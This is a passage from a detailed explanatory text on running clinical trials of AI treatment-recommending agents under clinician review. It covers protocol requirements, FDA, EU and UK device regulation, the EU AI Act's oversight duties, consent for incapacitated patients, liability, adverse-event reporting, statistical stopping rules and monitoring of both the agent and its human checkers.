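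### What the protocol must fix

SPIRIT-AI is a checklist for the protocol of an AI trial, the plan written beforehand, and CONSORT-AI is a checklist for the report written afterwards. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the general checklist for protocols. Its developers started with 26 candidate items, surveyed 103 people interested in the subject and agreed the final list at a meeting of 31 people. Under SPIRIT-AI, investigators should describe the AI intervention clearly, including the instructions for using it.

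When a clinician checks an agent's recommendations, the intervention includes the people and the rules around the software. Just as a drug trial specifies the dose and the route, the protocol has to specify the agent's exact version, the measurements it reads and how old they may be, when it makes recommendations, and what staff do when data are missing or the server fails. It also has to state who may act as a checker, what training they receive, what they see and in what order, how long they have to answer, and which harms justify a veto. Without these details, another hospital could install the same software and end up with a different joint policy.

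Before enrolment, the trial team needs to fix the outcome, the unit of randomisation, any margin, the stopping rules and how the analysis will handle vetoes. Otherwise, once results begin to arrive, the team can nearly always find a group of accepted recommendations that did well.

The protocol must state whether the agent may change during the trial. The simplest rule is to lock the agent. If developers retrain it halfway through, the trial estimates an average over two agents, each tested on only half of the patients, and the hospital may later use the version with less evidence. The main text of Ying and colleagues' paper gives no version number and does not say whether iNCDSS changed during the 11 months of enrolment. Ying and colleagues followed the general CONSORT guideline, whereas Benrimoh and colleagues used CONSORT-AI for AID-ME.

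A locked agent may still need repairs during the trial, for example if a laboratory changes its units or someone discovers a dangerous fault. The protocol can allow these repairs if the team logs the date, the reason and the patients affected, and tests the repaired version in shadow mode before using it with patients again. The trial can continue after a repair that restores the agent's intended recommendations, but if retraining gives the agent a different policy, the team should start a new trial or at least analyse each version separately, comparing its patients with control patients from the same months.

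Some developers may want the agent to keep learning from patients during the trial. Randomisation still allows a fair comparison, but the trial then tests the whole procedure of using and updating the agent. The result would not show that the final version is safe, because only the last patients would have received its recommendations. In a first trial, where the clinicians are also learning how to check the agent, results are much easier to interpret if the agent is locked.

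## Permission, consent and responsibility

Before a team can use its protocol on patients, an ethics committee has to approve the study, and if the agent counts as a medical device, the device regulator may have to agree as well. American law exempts some software from device regulation on roughly the ground that a clinician checks its recommendations, but few learned treatment agents would qualify.

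### When a clinician's review exempts software

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency last revised on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It works from medical information, such as single test results or clinical guidelines.
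- It supports a health professional's decision and does not issue a directive.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last of these, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also notes that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. Its examples of regulated devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis, and software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug. The stroke software closely resembles an agent that recommends when to start vasopressin. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA did not define "time-critical", but a team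 would struggle to argue that the term excludes treatment for septic shock.

Repeated measurements are another obstacle to exemption. FDA treats a single blood-pressure result as medical information, but it classes hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. An agent that reads vital signs every hour, as the OVISS agent would, probably wouldn't qualify for this reason too. FDA would, however, exempt software that reads a patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluids.

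The 2026 revision relaxed the rule against directives. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This will rarely help a trial team, because a decision is worth testing only when clinicians are unsure which option is better. The agency can also withdraw the concession for a product or a whole category, according to DLA Piper (2026).

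Even when a decision isn't urgent, clinicians must be able to see why the software recommends a treatment. FDA asks for a plain description of the method, the data and the validation studies, plus the patient information behind each recommendation and a note of anything missing. It allows the method to be machine learning. But a doctor who knows that the AI Clinician sorted past patients into 750 clusters still cannot tell why a particular patient should get 0.20 µg/kg/min rather than 0.12. In another of FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments from published studies still counts as a device even though the decision isn't urgent, partly because the user cannot read the full studies.

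European device law has no equivalent exemption. It covers software whose maker intends it to inform treatment decisions, so it applies even when a human makes the decision.

### What regulators require for the trial

Once the agent counts as a device, a study of its safety or performance on patients is generally a clinical investigation. Shadow mode often carries lighter duties because the output cannot affect treatment, but the team should ask the regulator first. A bedside study in which doctors could change a prescription because of the advice may still be a clinical investigation, even if the team registers it as observational, as the AI Clinician's developers did with XP2.

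| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grading | Significant or non-significant risk to participants | Class IIa, IIb or III for treatment advice, by the worst harm a decision could cause | Class I, IIa, IIb or III |
| Who must agree | An ethics board, and FDA if the risk is significant | An ethics committee, and the national authority for class III | An ethics committee, and the device regulator must not object |
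| Regulator's usual review time | 30 days | 45 days for class III, once the application is complete | 60 days |
| Major changes to the agent | FDA approval | 38 days' notice, during which the authority may refuse | The regulator's agreement |

An agent that chooses vasopressor doses would almost certainly count as a significant-risk device in the United States. In the EU it would probably be class III, since a wrong decision could kill the patient. An EU trial of a non-invasive device in the lower classes can usually start once the authority confirms that the application is complete, unless the ethics committee objects. The UK column describes the rules in Great Britain; Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

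In all three places, the team has to give reviewers a file that describes the device and its intended use. For an agent, the file should give the exact software version, the patients and decision the agent is intended for, the readings it uses, the known hazards, the earlier test results and how clinicians will check its recommendations. If the team writes that an intensive-care doctor reviews every recommendation, a hospital that lets a nurse approve them at night is using the device in a way nobody has permitted.

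Permission, consent and responsibility are all more complicated when the agent changes during the trial. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has examined this problem with developers. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* discusses how to define the intended purpose of a system whose functions evolve, and how a plan approved in advance might permit certain updates. A trial team could use such a plan for repairs, but retraining that produces a new policy is much harder to describe in advance.

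### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to device law. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it under the device rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. That includes all agents in class IIa or above. Parliament narrowed the definition of a "safety component" in the 2026 Omnibus, the law that amended the Act, but this change does not affect an agent that is the whole product.

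The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The duties for devices may change again before they apply, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

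Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of dangerous recommendations they must catch. A hospital could provide a reject button, a training course and a named doctor, and its clinicians might still miss a fifth of those recommendations.

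These duties apply when a maker puts the system on the market or into service. A trial normally comes earlier and falls under device law. The Act has its own scheme for testing in real-world conditions, which originally covered only stand-alone systems. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission proposed extending the scheme to medical devices, and Taylor Wessing says the agreed text does so. Testing under the scheme does not replace ethics review or authorisation under device law. A team that hopes to sell its agent after 2028 should still design the clinician's check with Article 14 in mind, because the trial will provide the best evidence that clinicians can oversee the system.

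### Consent when the patient cannot give it

Many patients with septic shock are confused, sedated or on a ventilator, so they cannot consent to a trial. The rules for including them depend on the country, and sometimes on whether the regulator treats the trial as a device trial or a drug trial.

For a device study in England and Wales, researchers normally ask a relative or friend what the patient would have wanted. This person, the consultee, gives advice rather than legal consent. If there is no time for this, a doctor outside the research team can agree to include the patient, or the researchers can follow an emergency procedure that the ethics committee has approved. In a drug trial, a legal representative gives consent for the patient. EVIS's *Participant Information Sheet* (2022), from a British trial of vasopressors in sepsis, tells relatives that a treating doctor may already have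 agreed to enter the patient if researchers tried and failed to reach the family and waiting would have delayed treatment.

If the protocol randomises patients to start vasopressin now or later, the regulator may consider the agent's trial a drug trial as well as a device trial, and both sets of rules could apply. The team should settle this before it writes any consent forms.

EU device law allows researchers to enrol a patient first and seek consent afterwards only in an emergency. They must also have scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the patient, and the study may add no more than minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The American exception for emergency research requires a life-threatening condition for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must consult the community beforehand. The European limit on added risk is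 easier to meet when both treatment options are already within usual practice. If an agent recommends doses that doctors rarely give, researchers could hardly show that the added risk is minimal just because a clinician checks its advice.

A team can reduce the need for emergency enrolment by running the agent in shadow mode until someone has consented on the patient's behalf. But the trial then misses the first hours of treatment, when an agent that advises on early vasopressin would be most active.

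Asking for consent afterwards can also distort the results if researchers exclude patients when they don't get permission to use their data. Suppose 30% of patients die, and researchers get permission for 90% of survivors but only 50% of those who died, because many families don't reply. Recorded mortality would be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or about 19%. If permission also depended on the trial group, an ineffective agent could appear to save lives. The protocol should state in advance, with the ethics committee's agreement, what happens to a patient's data when nobody replies and when somebody refuses.

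#### What to tell patients and families

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, says patients cannot give valid consent unless they understand how the technology influences their treatment. MIMS's *Understanding AI and consent* advises clinicians to explain that recommendations combine the AI's assessment with the clinician's own. That explanation is too vague for a trial, where the family should know that the agent learned from earlier patients' records, that nobody has yet shown whether it improves care, and that a doctor may be asked under the protocol to follow advice they would not have chosen but do not consider dangerous.

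Telling patients that "a doctor approves every dose" is accurate but too reassuring, because physicians in the Imperial simulation let through about one in six unsafe recommendations. The consent leaflet should describe the doctor's check as a safeguard that can fail, and explain that patients can leave the trial and receive ordinary care.

NHS England advises that consent may be implied, for confidentiality purposes, when software uses data to inform an individual's care. This implied consent allows the agent to read the patient's chart, but it does not count as agreement to take part in an experiment.

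### The AI Clinician's consent form

Doctors can be research participants too, as the AI Clinician's first hospital study shows. Imperial College London's *Informed Consent Form for Adults with Capacity* (2022) was probably for the off-duty doctors who evaluated the agent's doses, since Imperial stated in the registry entry that "no patient consent is required" and excluded patients who had opted out of having their data used for research. Signatories confirm that they have read the information sheet and had their questions answered, that they know they may withdraw, and that authorised people may inspect the research data.

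An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion on 25 January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The arrangement was reasonable because the agent's output could not reach the patients' own doctors.

In XP2, Imperial College London listed refusal to participate as a reason to exclude doctors, but for patients it listed only an opt-out from research use of their data. This arrangement would be much harder to justify at the bedside, because a patient may be willing to share records but object to an experimental agent influencing their treatment. An opt-out from data sharing should not replace a choice about the agent's involvement in their care.

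Clinicians need to know who will see their responses, because the log records every dangerous recommendation they approve. If a head of department leads the trial, junior doctors may find it hard to refuse and may worry that poor results will harm their careers. The team can have someone with no authority over the doctors invite them, and can keep individual results from employers unless a patient is at risk. Lawyers may still be able to obtain the log after an injury, so the team shouldn't promise complete secrecy. Doctors who distrust the agent may also decline more often than enthusiasts, and the trial would then mainly measure how well enthusiasts check it.

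### Who answers for harm

Suppose the agent recommends a large volume of fluid at night for a patient with heart failure. A doctor responsible for 20 patients approves it within seconds, and fluid fills the patient's lungs. A court considering negligence would usually ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have approved the recommendation. The hospital may be liable for its employee's mistake or for having too few staff, and the developer for a faulty product. Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* describes liability as "still murky territory", though the organisation warns clinicians elsewhere that they are likely to be held responsible even when AI has supported the decision.

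Legal risk encourages doctors to veto unnecessarily, because refusing an unusual recommendation, even a good one, rarely exposes them to blame in the way that approving one does. If the agent recommends early vasopressin, the doctor refuses and the patient dies, the doctor has still given ordinary care, which is the standard that courts apply. The family would also have to show that the vetoed treatment would probably have saved the patient.

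There are good reasons to hold the checking clinician responsible. The clinician can examine the patient, knows things that are not in the record and has the power to reject a recommendation. Patients also need an identifiable person who is responsible for their care, and a clinician who isn't held responsible may stop reading the recommendations.

The argument is weaker when the checker has little control. The doctor at three in the morning did not choose the agent, its error rate or the number of patients. A checker may never have met the patient. Shared CAIRE, a British research project, evaluated several forms of AI support, including one in which software deals with patients directly and a clinician later approves or vetoes its decisions. Holding checkers responsible for things they can't control gives developers and hospitals a convenient person to blame, and less reason to improve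 the system.

Another argument against placing all the responsibility on the checker is that a team planning for an imperfect catch rate has already accepted that some dangerous recommendations will get through. It cannot then treat each one as a doctor's personal failure. Blame is also unlikely to prevent automation bias, which affected even physicians trained in using AI.

The fairest arrangement divides responsibility according to control. The clinician should answer for approving a recommendation unread or ignoring a hazard they recognised. The sponsor, the organisation that runs the trial, should answer for the agent's errors and for any failures to catch them that it could have predicted. The hospital should answer for staffing. Patients should not have to wait while these parties argue, so the sponsor should arrange compensation that does not depend on proving fault. EU device law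 requires insurance or a similar arrangement for trial participants, but this need not cover harm that was nobody's fault. The parties can agree in writing which of them pays, but they cannot take away a patient's right to sue.

### Reporting serious events

The sponsor also has to report certain injuries to the authorities. For British device studies, the University of Leicester's *Processing and Reporting Serious Adverse Events, Serious Adverse Device Effects* (2024) defines a serious adverse event as one that led to death or a serious deterioration in health, such as a life-threatening illness, permanent impairment or a longer hospital stay. Such events are common in septic shock whatever the treatment, so someone has to judge whether the agent contributed. They should also consider whether the clinician's check contributed, since a delay in checking a sound recommendation can harm a patient.

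A trial's sponsor may have to report a dangerous recommendation even if a clinician vetoed it and nobody was injured. Under EU device law, sponsors must report a device deficiency that might have led to a serious adverse event if nobody had intervened. A veto is an intervention, so a recommendation for a potentially fatal dose could qualify. US rules for device trials focus on serious effects that have occurred and that the trial plan did not anticipate in kind, severity or frequency. A sponsor might therefore have to report the same vetoed recommendation in the EU but not in the US.

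Staff may not recognise such events. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, there is little understanding of what counts as an adverse event related to an AI device, or of when to report it. Reportable vetoes could be frequent, so the team should agree with the regulator beforehand which need an individual report and which can go into a regular summary. EU guidance gives sponsors at most two days to report an event that indicates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and seven for most others. Somebody therefore has to review safety vetoes every day, including weekends.

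## Safety monitoring while the trial runs

A trial team has to review vetoes daily to meet regulators' deadlines, and it can use the same review to decide whether to continue the trial. The team first has to decide which events count, how many are too many and who may switch the agent off. It also needs a monitoring board, a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians who review the data as they accumulate and can advise stopping.

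### What to count

| Event | Example | How the team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harm | A patient's glucose falls so low that they need help | Staff reports, and comparison with the control group |
| Near miss | A clinician vetoes a litre of fluid for a patient with heart failure | Review of every veto |
| Dangerous recommendation carried out | A clinician approves the same litre | Automatic checks on every approval, and review of a sample |
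| Harm from vetoing good advice | A clinician refuses a vasopressor and the patient's blood pressure stays low for hours | Follow-up of patients after a veto |
| Technical fault | The agent uses a blood-pressure reading from four hours ago | Automatic checks and staff reports |

A team that counted only patient harm would learn of a problem too late. Suppose a trial of 100 patients produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are dangerous. Clinicians stop 16, and each of the other 4 has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is then 0.2, so the team will probably see none. If the agent were twice as dangerous, the expected number would be 0.4, and the team would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. But there would be about 40 dangerous recommendations instead of 20, and reviewers would probably notice the increase.

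Harm from vetoing good advice is the hardest kind to count. The team can follow every patient whose recommendation was vetoed for a fixed time, such as six hours, and ask reviewers to assess the cases of those who got worse. If the reviewers think the veto was unreasonable and the vetoed treatment might have prevented the decline, the team records a possible harm. This count is rough, but without it the trial's safety data would leave out harm from vetoes.

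#### Reviewers who do not know the source

As in shadow mode, reviewers should judge each treatment without being told whether the agent or a doctor chose it, using the record as it stood at the time. The team should mix in doctors' plans from control patients, so that reviewers cannot assume the agent made every recommendation they see. An unusual dose may still reveal that the agent chose the treatment. Reviewers can record who they think chose each treatment, and if they are usually right, the blinding has failed.

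Reviewers who know that a patient died tend to judge the treatment more harshly. Splitting the review between two panels can prevent this. The first panel isn't told what happened to the patient and judges whether the recommendation was dangerous. The second is told the outcome, but not the patient's trial group, and judges whether the treatment contributed to it.

Reviewers can check every veto, but approvals are more numerous and include the dangerous recommendations that clinicians missed. At the rates in the Imperial simulation, 1,000 recommendations would include about 700 approvals, 3 of them dangerous. A reviewer who read a random 10% of the approvals would miss all 3 about 73% of the time. The software should therefore test every approved recommendation against the written hazard scenarios, and reviewers should also read a random sample to look for dangers that the scenarios don't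 cover. In a first bedside study with few patients, reviewers can read every recommendation.

### What zero events can exclude

A team that has seen no serious events still needs to know how common they could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

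| Patients with no event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The top two rows match the 16-patient insulin study and the agent's group in the Shanghai trial, neither of which had any severe hypoglycaemia. When no events occur, the rule of three gives a quick approximation of the upper limit, 3/n. *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab*, a report on a cancer trial, uses the rule for treatment responses, but it works for any event. It gives 19% for 16 patients, which is slightly too high, and 4% for 75.

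The n in the formula has to be the number of patients, not recommendations, because recommendations for the same patient are not independent. The limit also applies only to events that staff would have noticed.

### A stopping rule that works patient by patient

Once events occur, the team needs a rule for when to stop the trial. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* recommends setting safety criteria in advance, even for trials without a control group. It describes a test for those trials, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, that the team applies after every patient. The test compares how well the results so far fit an acceptable event rate and an unacceptable one.

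Suppose an event is a patient receiving at least one dangerous recommendation that a clinician had approved. The team would accept events in 2% of patients but not in 6%. It wants at most a 5% chance of stopping the trial if the true rate is 2%, and at most a 10% chance of failing to stop it if the true rate is 6%.

An event is three times as likely at the unacceptable rate (0.06 / 0.02 = 3). A patient without one is slightly less likely (0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.96). After n patients and d events, the team multiplies these together, and it stops when

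3ᵈ × (0.94 / 0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵈ ≥ (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

stop when d ≥ 2.53 + 0.0365n

The team can print the result on a card before the trial starts:

| Event | Stop if it occurs within the first |
|---|---|
| 3rd | 12 patients |
| 4th | 40 patients |
| 5th | 67 patients |
| 6th | 94 patients |

Two events are never enough to trigger the rule, even if they occur in the first two patients. The team should still review both cases immediately, because a serious fault can be obvious from one patient.

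Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the team would declare the rate acceptable and stop testing. With no events, the test would reach this limit after 55 patients. A trial team should ignore the limit, because the agent could still become dangerous later. The test in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) also continues until the data show excess risk. Ignoring the lower limit slightly raises the chance of a false stop, to at most 1 in 18, however long the trial runs.

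The 10% error rate no longer applies, because a trial may end before enough evidence builds up. If the true rate is 6%, the team has about a 54% chance of stopping by the 94th patient, which many teams would find too slow.

#### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian rule starts from a prior, a statement of which event rates seem plausible before the trial, and updates it after each patient or group of patients. As *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* sets out, the team stops when

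Pr(event rate > highest acceptable rate, given the data) > c

The cutoff c is usually between 0.80 and 0.95. The team simulates the trial many times and chooses a cutoff that rarely stops the trial at the acceptable rate and usually stops it at the unacceptable one.

The comparison with Wald's test uses 2% as the highest acceptable rate, a cutoff of 0.95, and a prior equivalent to data from 25 earlier patients, one of whom had an event.

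| | Wald's test | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Events needed to stop by patient 12, 40 and 67 | 3, 4 and 5 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Chance of stopping within 94 patients if the rate is 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Chance of stopping within 94 patients if the rate is 6% | 54% | 77% |

The Bayesian rule detects more only because it is less strict. With a cutoff of 0.98, it would require the same number of events as Wald's test at all three points. The less strict version is probably the better choice for a first bedside study, because a late stop exposes more patients to danger, whereas a false stop takes the team some weeks to review.

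Cancer researchers already use stopping rules. *PIONEER-Panc*, the protocol of a pancreatic cancer trial, allows for stopping a treatment if there is more than an 80% chance that its rate of serious side effects exceeds 30%. The researchers turned this into simple counts of patients with serious side effects, which are 5 of the first 10, 8 of the first 20 or 12 of the first 30.

#### Harm that takes time to appear

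These rules assume that the team knows each patient's result before the next patient enters. That is reasonable for a dangerous dose, which reviewers can identify within a day, but not for kidney damage or death within 90 days. If ten more patients enrol while the team waits for the first patient's result, even a rule applied after every patient cannot stop the trial in time to protect them.

*A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* is the protocol for a trial in which researchers plan to count complications for 90 days after treatment. They will suspend enrolment after the sixth patient until these results are in. A trial of a treatment agent could also wait for complication results at the planned pause in its first bedside study.

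### Looks by a monitoring board

An absolute limit on deaths makes no sense in septic shock, because about three in ten patients die under ordinary care. In a randomised trial, the monitoring board can instead compare deaths between the two groups, usually at a few planned points called interim looks.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, warned that the more often researchers test their accumulating data, the more likely they are to find a significant difference between equally good treatments. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of such a false alarm is about 19%. For up to ten tests, he advised stopping only for a difference significant at the 1% level.

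Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts very strict and relaxes. According to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), the test statistic at look j of K has to exceed c × √(K / j), where c is a constant that keeps the overall error rate at the chosen level. With four looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the P values needed to stop are:

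| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.043 |

O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds suit tests for benefit, since a benefit seen early in a trial may be due to chance. They are too strict for harm at the start, when the clinicians have the least practice at checking recommendations and the agent's faults are least known. The board can set different thresholds for benefit and harm, as the kidney-injury alert trial described below did. If it wants to analyze the data at irregular times, for example after a cluster of near misses, it can use an error-spending function, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the analyses as the trial proceeds. *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes* (2025) notes that this method does not require the number or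 timing of analyses to be set in advance.

Boards use judgment when applying these thresholds. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) quotes the view that a trial has one clear boundary for benefit and several vaguer ones "whose crossing worries" the board. Using judgment is sensible because a board may know something the test does not include, such as three near misses with the same cause. The protocol should allow the board to stop the trial earlier than the rule requires, but require it to give written reasons if it continues after the rule has been met.

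### Harm in two hospitals out of six

A board can also miss harm if it looks only at the overall results. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians when a patient's kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. The pop-up linked to a list of low-risk tests, but it was not a learned agent and recommended no particular treatment. The trial randomised 6,030 patients in six American hospitals.

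Overall, the alert made no difference. Among patients with the alert, 21.3% had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without it. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without it.

| | Patients | Relative risk of death with the alert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
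| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

An external board assessed the trial four times but never looked at each hospital separately. Its guidelines were to stop the trial for a P value of 0.001 or less for benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm. The final P value for deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals was 0.003, which would have met the harm threshold if the board had applied it to those hospitals. Wilson's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) explains that the formal interim analysis could not have revealed the problem because it took place before either hospital had enrolled anyone. Each hospital had the authority to stop by itself, but the investigators did not know which patients were in which group until enrolment ended, so only the board was in a position to notice the problem.

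The deaths may still have been due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and they call the finding hypothesis generating. Adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58. But mortality among similar patients in those two hospitals before the trial had also been 8.6%, so the control group's mortality was not unusually low. Later evidence on deaths with such alerts is not alarming, but *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, found no association with lower mortality.

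The researchers read the file of every patient who had died in the two hospitals, but could not tell from them whether the alert had caused any deaths. The patients had died of the usual causes, such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. The researchers had suspected that alerted doctors were giving too much fluid, but the data did not support this. If the alert did cause deaths, it may have done so in a different way in each patient, for example by distracting a doctor from something more urgent.

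The alerts were accurate, and a clinician made every treatment decision after them, so a count of dangerous recommendations would have been zero. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), distinguish monitoring a model's technical performance from monitoring its clinical impact. Only monitoring of clinical impact could have detected this harm. The board of a trial with a clinician check therefore needs to compare patient outcomes between the trial groups, in addition to counting what the agent recommended.

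If the board tests six hospitals separately at the 5% level, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. A single hospital may also have too few patients to reveal a problem. The board can use a hospital's results to trigger a pause and a closer look, and reserve a full stop for stronger evidence. It should also decide in advance how to group hospitals, such as by teaching status, night staffing and previous experience with the agent.

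*Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* (Coons, 2021) reports that Wilson's team redesigned its later studies to start in teaching hospitals only. An external board reviews safety halfway through recruitment there, before the other hospitals join, and again after they have begun enrolling. Starting in teaching hospitals protects patients in smaller hospitals from faults that would show up in any hospital, but the board would need the later review to detect problems specific to the smaller ones.

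### Monitoring the agent

Zhao recommends monitoring the distribution of an agent's actions, the quality of its data and how often clinicians override it. Zhao argues that a substantial change should lead to a review or a return to an earlier version. The shadow-mode run provides the baseline for each measure.

The software should check every reading's age, unit and plausibility before the agent uses it, and withhold the recommendation if an essential reading is missing or too old. The team should also track the share of recommendations withheld, by hospital and hour. If that share rises at night in one hospital, nurses there may be entering readings late, and the patients who need help most could be getting no recommendations.

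Unfamiliar patients are harder to detect because their records may contain no errors. For an agent like the AI Clinician, the software can report how many past patients were in the same state and received the recommended treatment. For other agents, it can compare separately trained versions, as described earlier. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) did this with five networks in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, and called in an expert whenever the networks' estimates of an action's value differed too widely. They tested the method only on synthetic patients.

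A shift in what the agent recommends is often the earliest sign of trouble. Suppose that an agent recommended vasopressors 30% of the time in shadow mode and now makes 200 recommendations a week. Ordinary variation should keep the weekly share within about

0.30 ± 3 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.20 to 0.40

A week at 45% would call for an explanation, though the real limits should be wider because these recommendations are not independent either. If the agent is locked, its rule cannot have changed, so the patients or the data must have changed. For example, a laboratory might switch from reporting lactate in mmol/L to mg/dL, which makes every value about nine times as large. The agent would then treat ordinary patients as if they were in severe shock.

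#### Oralytics, an agent that kept learning

A shift is harder to interpret when the agent is still learning. In the Oralytics trial, 79 dental patients in Los Angeles used an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app for 70 days. Twice a day, an agent decided whether to send each patient a message encouraging them to brush. Every Sunday, it updated its policy using all the data collected so far. No clinician checked the messages, which was reasonable for an action as harmless as a reminder.

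Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how they sorted possible faults by severity:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants get far too many or too few messages, or the system fails to save data | Immediate email to the engineers, urgent repair |
| Yellow | The agent cannot learn or personalise, but a backup is working | Immediate email, less urgent repair |
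| Green | The fault affects only the later analysis | Record it |

Staff also checked the number of messages each participant received every day. One yellow fault appeared only as the trial grew. With more participants, the agent's software exceeded another part of the system's limit on requests per minute and got back empty replies. A test with ten participants would probably have missed this.

Staff discovered another fault when their screens showed that only a small fraction of participants had any messages scheduled. The agent was working properly, but the program that passed on its decisions had not waited long enough for them and had sent out blank schedules. Trella and colleagues graded this fault green, although participants were missing the intervention. Missing reminders did little harm, but in a treatment trial, a missing vasopressor recommendation could leave a patient in shock.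 The team should therefore grade faults by their potential harm to the patient, regardless of which program caused them.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* that an engineering fault made the data of 7 of the 79 participants unusable. A team should therefore check regularly that it can reconstruct a patient's recommendations from its log. If it discovers only at the end of the trial that the log is faulty, it cannot use the log to count the dangerous recommendations the agent made.

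The researchers also checked whether the agent had really learned anything. On mornings when the participant had been brushing poorly and had not opened the app the day before, the agent's estimate of the benefit of a message rose during the trial. Similar rises appeared by chance when the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from messages in that situation. In other situations the learning seemed to be real. An agent that updates itself can therefore change its recommendations in response to noise. With reminders, this wastes a few messages. With drugs, someone would have to approve each update before it reached patients, and the stopping rule would need to start again for each new policy, since results from earlier patients are weak evidence of its safety.

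### Monitoring the clinicians who check

The team also has to know whether the check still works. The simplest measure is the veto rate, but it is ambiguous. Suppose that clinicians veto 30% of recommendations in the first month and 15% in the sixth. This invented example shows three ways in which that could happen, per 1,000 recommendations:

| | Month 1 | Month 6, safer advice | Month 6, better judgement | Month 6, weaker checking |
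|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations | 20 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous ones vetoed | 17 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Safe ones vetoed | 284 | 143 | 133 | 140 |
| All vetoes | 301 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The total number of vetoes is the same in all three month 6 scenarios. To tell them apart, the team needs independent reviewers to count the agent's dangerous recommendations without knowing which ones clinicians vetoed. If the number has fallen and clinicians still catch most of them, the advice has become safer. If the agent is locked, only a change in the patients or the data can explain this. If the number is steady and clinicians catch as many as before, they have learned to stop vetoing safe advice. If the number is steady but clinicians catch fewer, the check has weakened, and the agent puts patients at greater risk even though its recommendations are no worse.

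Real dangers are rare, so the team can supplement them with test cases. Each month, clinicians judge simulated patients with known hazards on a training screen, so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. Even 20 dangerous test cases a month give an imprecise estimate of the share clinicians catch. If they catch 17, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%, and if they catch 10, it runs from 27% to 73%. These intervals overlap, so the team should combine several months of results before concluding that checking has declined, unless the fall is very large. Clinicians may also try harder when they know a case is a test.

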